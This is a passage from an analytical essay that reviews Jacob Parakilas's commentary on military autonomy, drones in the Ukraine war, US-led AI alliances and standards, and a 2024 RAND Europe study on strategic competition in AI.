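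This complicates the 2018 claim about the balance of power. Parakilas and Bryce asked whether an autonomous aircraft was a more powerful weapon than a piloted one. By the later argument, an autonomous weapon could shift the balance simply because a rival believed it was better, or fail to shift it because the rival had not noticed.

Parakilas also considered that the technology might disappoint. In *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* (The Diplomat, January 2021), his main evidence was the self-driving car, which had suffered repeated setbacks despite billions of dollars of investment. Military robots would face either equally messy surroundings, as when delivering supplies, or fast and unpredictable combat. They would also be as vulnerable to hacking and sabotage as other computers. If the technology fell short, air forces that had counted on cheap drones to fill out their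 fleets might need cheaper piloted aircraft, and navies might have to return to simple, durable ships for hunting submarines.

Parakilas found it ironic that campaigners for a ban and the military's own technologists might for once want the same thing, since a weapon that does not work properly is also unlikely to be able to obey the laws of war.

The warning about procurement is sensible, since a navy that buys the wrong kind of ship has to use it for decades. The comparison with cars is weaker than it was, now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Parakilas also wrote that there was no reason for security officials to accept a higher failure rate than civilian regulators would. But they have an obvious reason to do so for a cheap drone with nobody on board, since a crash costs only the price of the drone. His argument is stronger for failures that kill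 the wrong people.

Parakilas himself based an argument on this kind of expendability three months later, in *The Coming Age of Strategic Annoyance* (The Diplomat, 2021). When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, reasoning that a lost drone did not justify killing people. Parakilas concluded that a country could repeatedly send small drones across a border with little risk of war. The defenders would have to stay constantly alert, and would often shoot down the drones with weapons that cost considerably more than the drones.

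### What the war in Ukraine suggests

All these columns came out before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war is the best available test of what Parakilas and Bryce wrote about the balance of power, and the results are mixed.

Drones cause about 80 per cent of casualties in the war, according to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill interviewed military, government and civilian participants for *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, and they credit Ukraine's drones with a significant part in halting the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945. The clearest case is at sea, where Ukraine could not build a conventional navy. Lowy Institute's *Lessons From Ukraine’s Strikes Into Russia* describes how it secured the western Black Sea with uncrewed strike vessels instead. Some of its naval drones can launch aerial drones, similar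 to what DARPA was trying to build in the air.

These weapons seem to have affected the balance of power, but a person steers many of them, and the 2018 claim was about autonomy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both sides extending remote control until operators were flying drones in real time at ranges once associated only with strategic weapons. So the claim may still be right as Parakilas and Bryce worded it, but their reasoning has held up less well. They listed expendability as one side of a trade-off, and it has turned out to matter far more than the flexibility that armed forces give up for it.

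The war also shows why autonomy may come next. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, a commercial satellite network, on its long-range drones. A drone that can finish its flight without a remote pilot is not vulnerable to this. It would not need anything like human judgement if a person picks the target and the machine only steers the last stretch. That steering is a skill, which is at the bottom of Cummings's ladder and the easiest thing to automate. Militaries will then be tempted to let the machine pick the target as well.

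Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to a revolution. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* calls the change evolutionary and doubts that technology alone will win wars. Parakilas made a similar argument in mid-2021 in *Is There Anything New Under the Technological Sun?*, where he described drones as refinements of older weapons. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that drones will stay decisive because defences against them are developing rapidly. CSIS (2025), by contrast, warned that Russia's mass launches of Shahed attack drones, which rose sharply from September 2024, could tip the war in Moscow's favour unless Ukraine got more help with air defence and Russia's supply of components was cut.

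The disagreement depends partly on which fight one looks at. On land, both sides have huge numbers of drones and keep adapting to each other, so drones have changed how the armies fight more than which one is ahead. In the Black Sea, only Russia had a fleet, but Ukraine's cheap uncrewed vessels made up much of the difference. Russia's Shahed campaign is closer to the strategic annoyance that Parakilas described, although Shaheds carry explosives. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch, which is the easy strike in Cummings's example, and Russia has made it dangerous by launching so many.

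The Carnegie Endowment judges that Russia and Ukraine have both moved far beyond prevailing Western practice, as Cummings's account of the X-47 would suggest. Russia and Ukraine had to adopt whatever worked, while the US Navy was free to turn its autonomous bomber into a tanker.

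## What has Parakilas argued about AI, great-power competition and US alliances?

The 2018 report by Cummings and colleagues recommended that countries develop their own AI expertise. Otherwise, Cummings and Roff wrote in the web version, they could come to depend on expertise "currently concentrated in the US and China". Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the Chinese venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, had predicted that every other country would become an "economic dependent" of the US or China to get the technology. In his chapter, Cukier, who had compared the spread of AI to that of mobile phones, thought this prediction overly cynical.

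Phones are a poor comparison for AI. People can mostly keep using phones they have bought, whatever happens between their government and the maker's, but a ministry that rents an AI model over the internet from a foreign company could lose access overnight. So even if AI spreads to every country, most of them could still depend on two countries for it.

Expertise in the most capable models is still highly concentrated in 2026. In *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council issue brief, Scott and Pan (2026) describe the United States as central to the global AI business. They see China as the rival supplier, offering open-source technology mainly to developing countries, in contrast to proprietary American AI.

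Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that this picture leaves out most of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines for advanced chips, and withholding them could cut a country off from such chips. Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest source of the raw material. Smaller countries therefore have some bargaining power, but being able to hold up chip production does not mean they can train a leading model. Using this kind of leverage can also weaken it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own industry.

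### The Commission's proposal and Parakilas's reply

In March 2021 Parakilas addressed how the United States should work with other countries on AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by Congress under a 2019 defence law, had just published its final report. The chapter *AI and Warfare* makes the military case for working with allies. The commissioners feared that if some allies adopted AI much faster than others, their forces would lose interoperability, the ability to work together through shared standards. For example, if American software passes a target from a sensor to a weapon in seconds, an ally whose officers still relay it by hand may be unable to take part.

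The Commission recommended closer cooperation on AI within NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also proposed an Atlantic-Pacific Security Technology Partnership to connect European and Asian allies. The partnership would include the Quad, a group of the United States, India, Japan and Australia.

Parakilas replied almost at once with *Is an "Alliance of Alliances" Around AI Feasible?* (The Diplomat, March 2021), writing that sweeping recommendations are easier to make than to carry out. He agreed that allies benefit from standards. The United States supplied its allies with everything from rations to fighter aircraft in the Second World War, and later persuaded NATO to adopt two common sizes of rifle and machine-gun ammunition, 5.56 mm and 7.62 mm. Countries outside NATO adopted them too, because joining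 an existing standard is cheaper than creating one.

Parakilas argued that AI software is harder to standardize than a rifle bullet, because it adapts and changes and because American allies have very different laws and public attitudes on surveillance. He expected that countries as different as Germany, Japan, India, Israel and Singapore would find it difficult to agree on even basic standards.

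He also thought the Commission underestimated the political obstacles. It treated China as the main competitor and Russia as an adversary, but India had fairly close military ties with Russia, and Israel had political ties with Russia and some trade with China. European Union countries often disagreed with Washington about China, and they had recently seen the United States use questionable national security arguments in trade disputes. Parakilas doubted that all these countries would join a project presented explicitly as a matter of national security.

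It was also unclear whether these countries wanted to work with one another. During the Cold War the United States had built a hub-and-spokes system, supporting Europe through NATO and its Asian allies separately, so the two groups had little need to cooperate. Abraham Denmark made a related point at a 2021 Wilson Center event on the Commission's proposals, *AI and Allies in the Indo-Pacific*, noting that no single institution connects the United States with its allies in that region. In the late 1940s these countries' only alternative to the United States was the Soviet Union. By 2021 they had more choice, so Parakilas concluded that Washington would have to offer them more unless there was "some clearer and more present danger". He could not see what the Commission planned to offer.

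### Is software so different from ammunition?

Parakilas was right that software changes, but a standard does not have to specify everything about a weapon. The 5.56 mm standard covers the cartridge, which each country can still fire from a rifle of its own design. An equivalent standard for AI would cover the messages that systems exchange, such as how they describe a target's type and position. Allied aircraft have long exchanged this kind of data through Link 16, a common military data network. The software at either end could change every week as long as the messages kept the same form.

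However, allies can share a message format without knowing whether to trust the messages. If a French system labels a vehicle as hostile with 90 per cent confidence and sends this to an American one, the figure is meaningful only if the French developers tested their system in similar conditions, and the next update could make the figure wrong. By contrast, a cartridge that passes inspection will behave in much the same way in any rifle built for it. Allies would need common tests for their AI systems, and would have to repeat them after every significant update.

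Those tests require shared data, and different laws on privacy and surveillance are a serious obstacle to sharing it. Scott and Pan wrote in June 2026 that allies still lacked common standards for governing data securely, a gap highlighted at a recent meeting convened by a NATO agency. So Parakilas overstated how hard it would be to connect allied systems, but he was right to expect problems over the rules.

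### The case for working together

On incentives, Parakilas was less fair to the Commission. His column came out on 3 March, a day after the date he gave for the report, and focused on the report's third chapter. The fifteenth chapter, NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, did set out what partners would get. It proposed a multilateral research institute with start-up costs paid by the United States, easier access for foreign researchers under existing visa programmes, and money to help countries buy alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure.

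Even so, this was probably not enough. The institute would have been in the United States, and a research centre is small compensation for a country that risks losing trade with China. The Commission also admitted that allies regularly did not know which American official to contact about AI.

*Agile Alliances*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already offered a better answer to the political objections. CSET conceded that allies would differ over China and Russia, so it proposed ten separate initiatives and listed six suitable partners for each. India is listed for privacy-preserving machine learning and the exchange of AI talent, but not for military interoperability. Israel is listed only for controls on the supply of chip-making technology to China. CSET also suggested that governments start by sharing non-sensitive data, such as weather records.

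In this scheme, India can exchange researchers with the United States without taking a position on Russia. The drawback is that it produces ten overlapping groups instead of one alliance. Interoperability, the hardest task, would also remain difficult, because the list for it includes Germany and Japan, two of the countries that Parakilas expected to struggle to agree on standards.

### What the allies have built

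No government set up the Atlantic-Pacific partnership. The closest equivalent, the AI Partnership for Defense, already existed when Parakilas wrote. The United States and twelve other countries had launched it in September 2020, and its founders included France, Israel, Japan and South Korea, but not India. European and Asian allies, as well as Israel, were therefore willing to join the same American-led group on military AI, which counts against some of Parakilas's doubts. But the group's stated aims were to share good practice on ethics and coordinate messages, which is much easier than agreeing on technical standards.

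In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership that also covers advanced technology. It connects an Atlantic ally with a Pacific one, as the Commission wanted, but all three countries already shared intelligence through the Five Eyes. In July 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still proposing to use AUKUS to make Australia and Britain trusted partners in frontier AI. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that the alliance's advantage will come from integrating AI across its digital systems, which suggests that NATO still had much of this integration to do in March 2026.

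Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the sort of clear danger that Parakilas had thought could bring allies together. The EU and the United States then cooperated closely on export controls and sanctions, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. This fits his reasoning, although the cooperation was about what Russia could buy and did not produce common AI standards. CERRE wants Europe to show Washington the value of similar cooperation on AI and China, so it evidently does not think Washington is convinced yet.

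American policy has since concentrated on exports. At a 2026 summit in India, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, presented the American AI Export Program. It includes new financing for buyers and a scheme to combine the products of partner countries' leading AI companies with the American "stack", the whole set of technology from chips to applications. The United States has also made separate agreements with India and Japan. The agreement with India covers regulation and digital infrastructure, so it did not require India to change its policy on Russia.

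This resembles how the United States spread its ammunition standards, by making it cheaper to adopt them than to build an alternative. But a NATO country can make its own 5.56 mm cartridges, and if it quarrels with the United States, it can still use those it has stored. Scott and Pan report that allies fear an American "kill switch", which would let the United States shut down their AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. They say this fear has encouraged "digital sovereignty", a loose term for policies that keep control of data and technology at home. These can include favouring domestic companies in public contracts, although in early 2026 Scott and Pan considered that more a potential problem for American firms than a current one.

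CERRE finds that the United States mainly treats allies as "export destinations". In 2021 Parakilas wrote mostly about whether allies shared Washington's view of China and Russia. By 2026 the allies' view of Washington was at least as large a problem, and he had touched on it only in his remark about trade.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a technical project, looks more like the cooperation that the Commission wanted. Scott and Pan call it an excellent starting point for sharing information about AI risks. They want the United States and Britain, which regularly test advanced AI, to share their results with other countries. Common tests would also help with the trust problem in military systems, though a military would be much less willing to publish its results.

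### Rivalry short of war

Three weeks after the alliance column, Parakilas criticised how Americans were discussing China. In *What's Missing in the New Cold War Stories?* (The Diplomat, March 2021), he argued that the many warnings about how China might win a war with the United States played down a much more likely way for the two to damage each other's interests. He is surely right that damage short of war is more likely, but that alone does not settle spending priorities. A war between two nuclear powers could do so much harm that even a small chance of one justifies a great deal of preparation.

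Parakilas also doubted that new technology had made older military limits irrelevant. In *Geography Still Leads Defense Policy*, also from that month, he took the Pentagon's new Pacific Deterrence Initiative as evidence that distance and location still mattered. In *The Trouble With V/STOL*, he argued that Britain's main military assets could not yet support its ambitious goals for the Indo-Pacific. The same limit applies to an AI alliance. Common software would help British and American forces work together in the Pacific, but Britain would still need ships and aircraft that could operate there.

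### The RAND Europe study of 2024

Parakilas returned to the strategic effects of AI in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND study he wrote with ten co-authors. The published report does not show which of the team's findings came from him. The British Ministry of Defence's AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned the study in March 2024, and the team had one month to do it. According to the report, the researchers reviewed about 200 sources, chosen from 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, industry, universities and other organisations. They also drew on seven outside workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries.

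They refined their framework with the two ministries that funded it. This probably made it more useful to officials, but also let the recipients of the advice help frame the problem.

The framework separates a country's potential for advantage from its ability to use that potential. A country might have excellent researchers and plenty of computing power but armed forces that are slow to adopt new technology. Cummings had made a similar point about the US Navy's autonomous bomber. Counting experts or chips is therefore not enough to show which country is ahead in military AI.

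The team gave priority to four groups of risks:

- False information, including deepfakes, could cause political trouble and mislead military leaders during a crisis.
- Armed groups and other non-state actors could gain new capabilities, in the worst case biological weapons.
- AI could change the balance between attack and defence, make conflicts more likely to escalate and weaken nuclear deterrence.
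- AGI, if anyone developed it, could bring catastrophic safety and security risks.

Two of these, disinformation and AGI, had only a small place in the 2018 report. The RAND team did not forecast when AGI would arrive, but considered the possible harm serious enough to plan for. They also complained that debate about military AI concentrated too much on AGI and autonomous weapons, much as Bryce and Parakilas had said of "killer robots" six years earlier. AGI can be one of the largest risks and still get too much attention, but saying so gives officials little help in deciding how much time to spend on it.

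Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, called "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects one of their most important findings. They presented their priorities as a first attempt that others should revise as the evidence improved. They also thought many of the risks could become opportunities, depending on how quickly states adapted. Their caution is reasonable after a month's work on a fast-moving subject, but it makes the findings hard to test because they are consistent with both good and bad outcomes.

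The team gave Britain more definite advice. They wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster while protecting themselves against its misuse, and the government to make military AI slower and costlier for hostile states and armed groups to deploy. They also recommended working on international rules, starting with broad agreement on responsible behaviour and moving later to binding agreements. In the meantime, small groups of countries could deal with urgent nuclear and biological risks.

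The team also recommended measures to build confidence and reduce the risk of escalation, both with allies such as the United States and with competitors such as China. In his 2021 column, Parakilas had noted how little the American Commission said about cooperating with China on AI, so on this point the RAND advice is closer to his column than to the Commission. This recommendation may be hard to combine with the advice on hostile states. If British officials considered China hostile, they would be trying to slow its military AI while asking it to be open about that work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits while competing fiercely, but it is easier to verify limits on missiles than on software.

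The study came out on 6 September 2024 and appears to be Parakilas's latest publication on AI. Its lead author returned to the subject without co-authors in a book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026), which covers the dangers of an escalating race for advanced AI or AGI.
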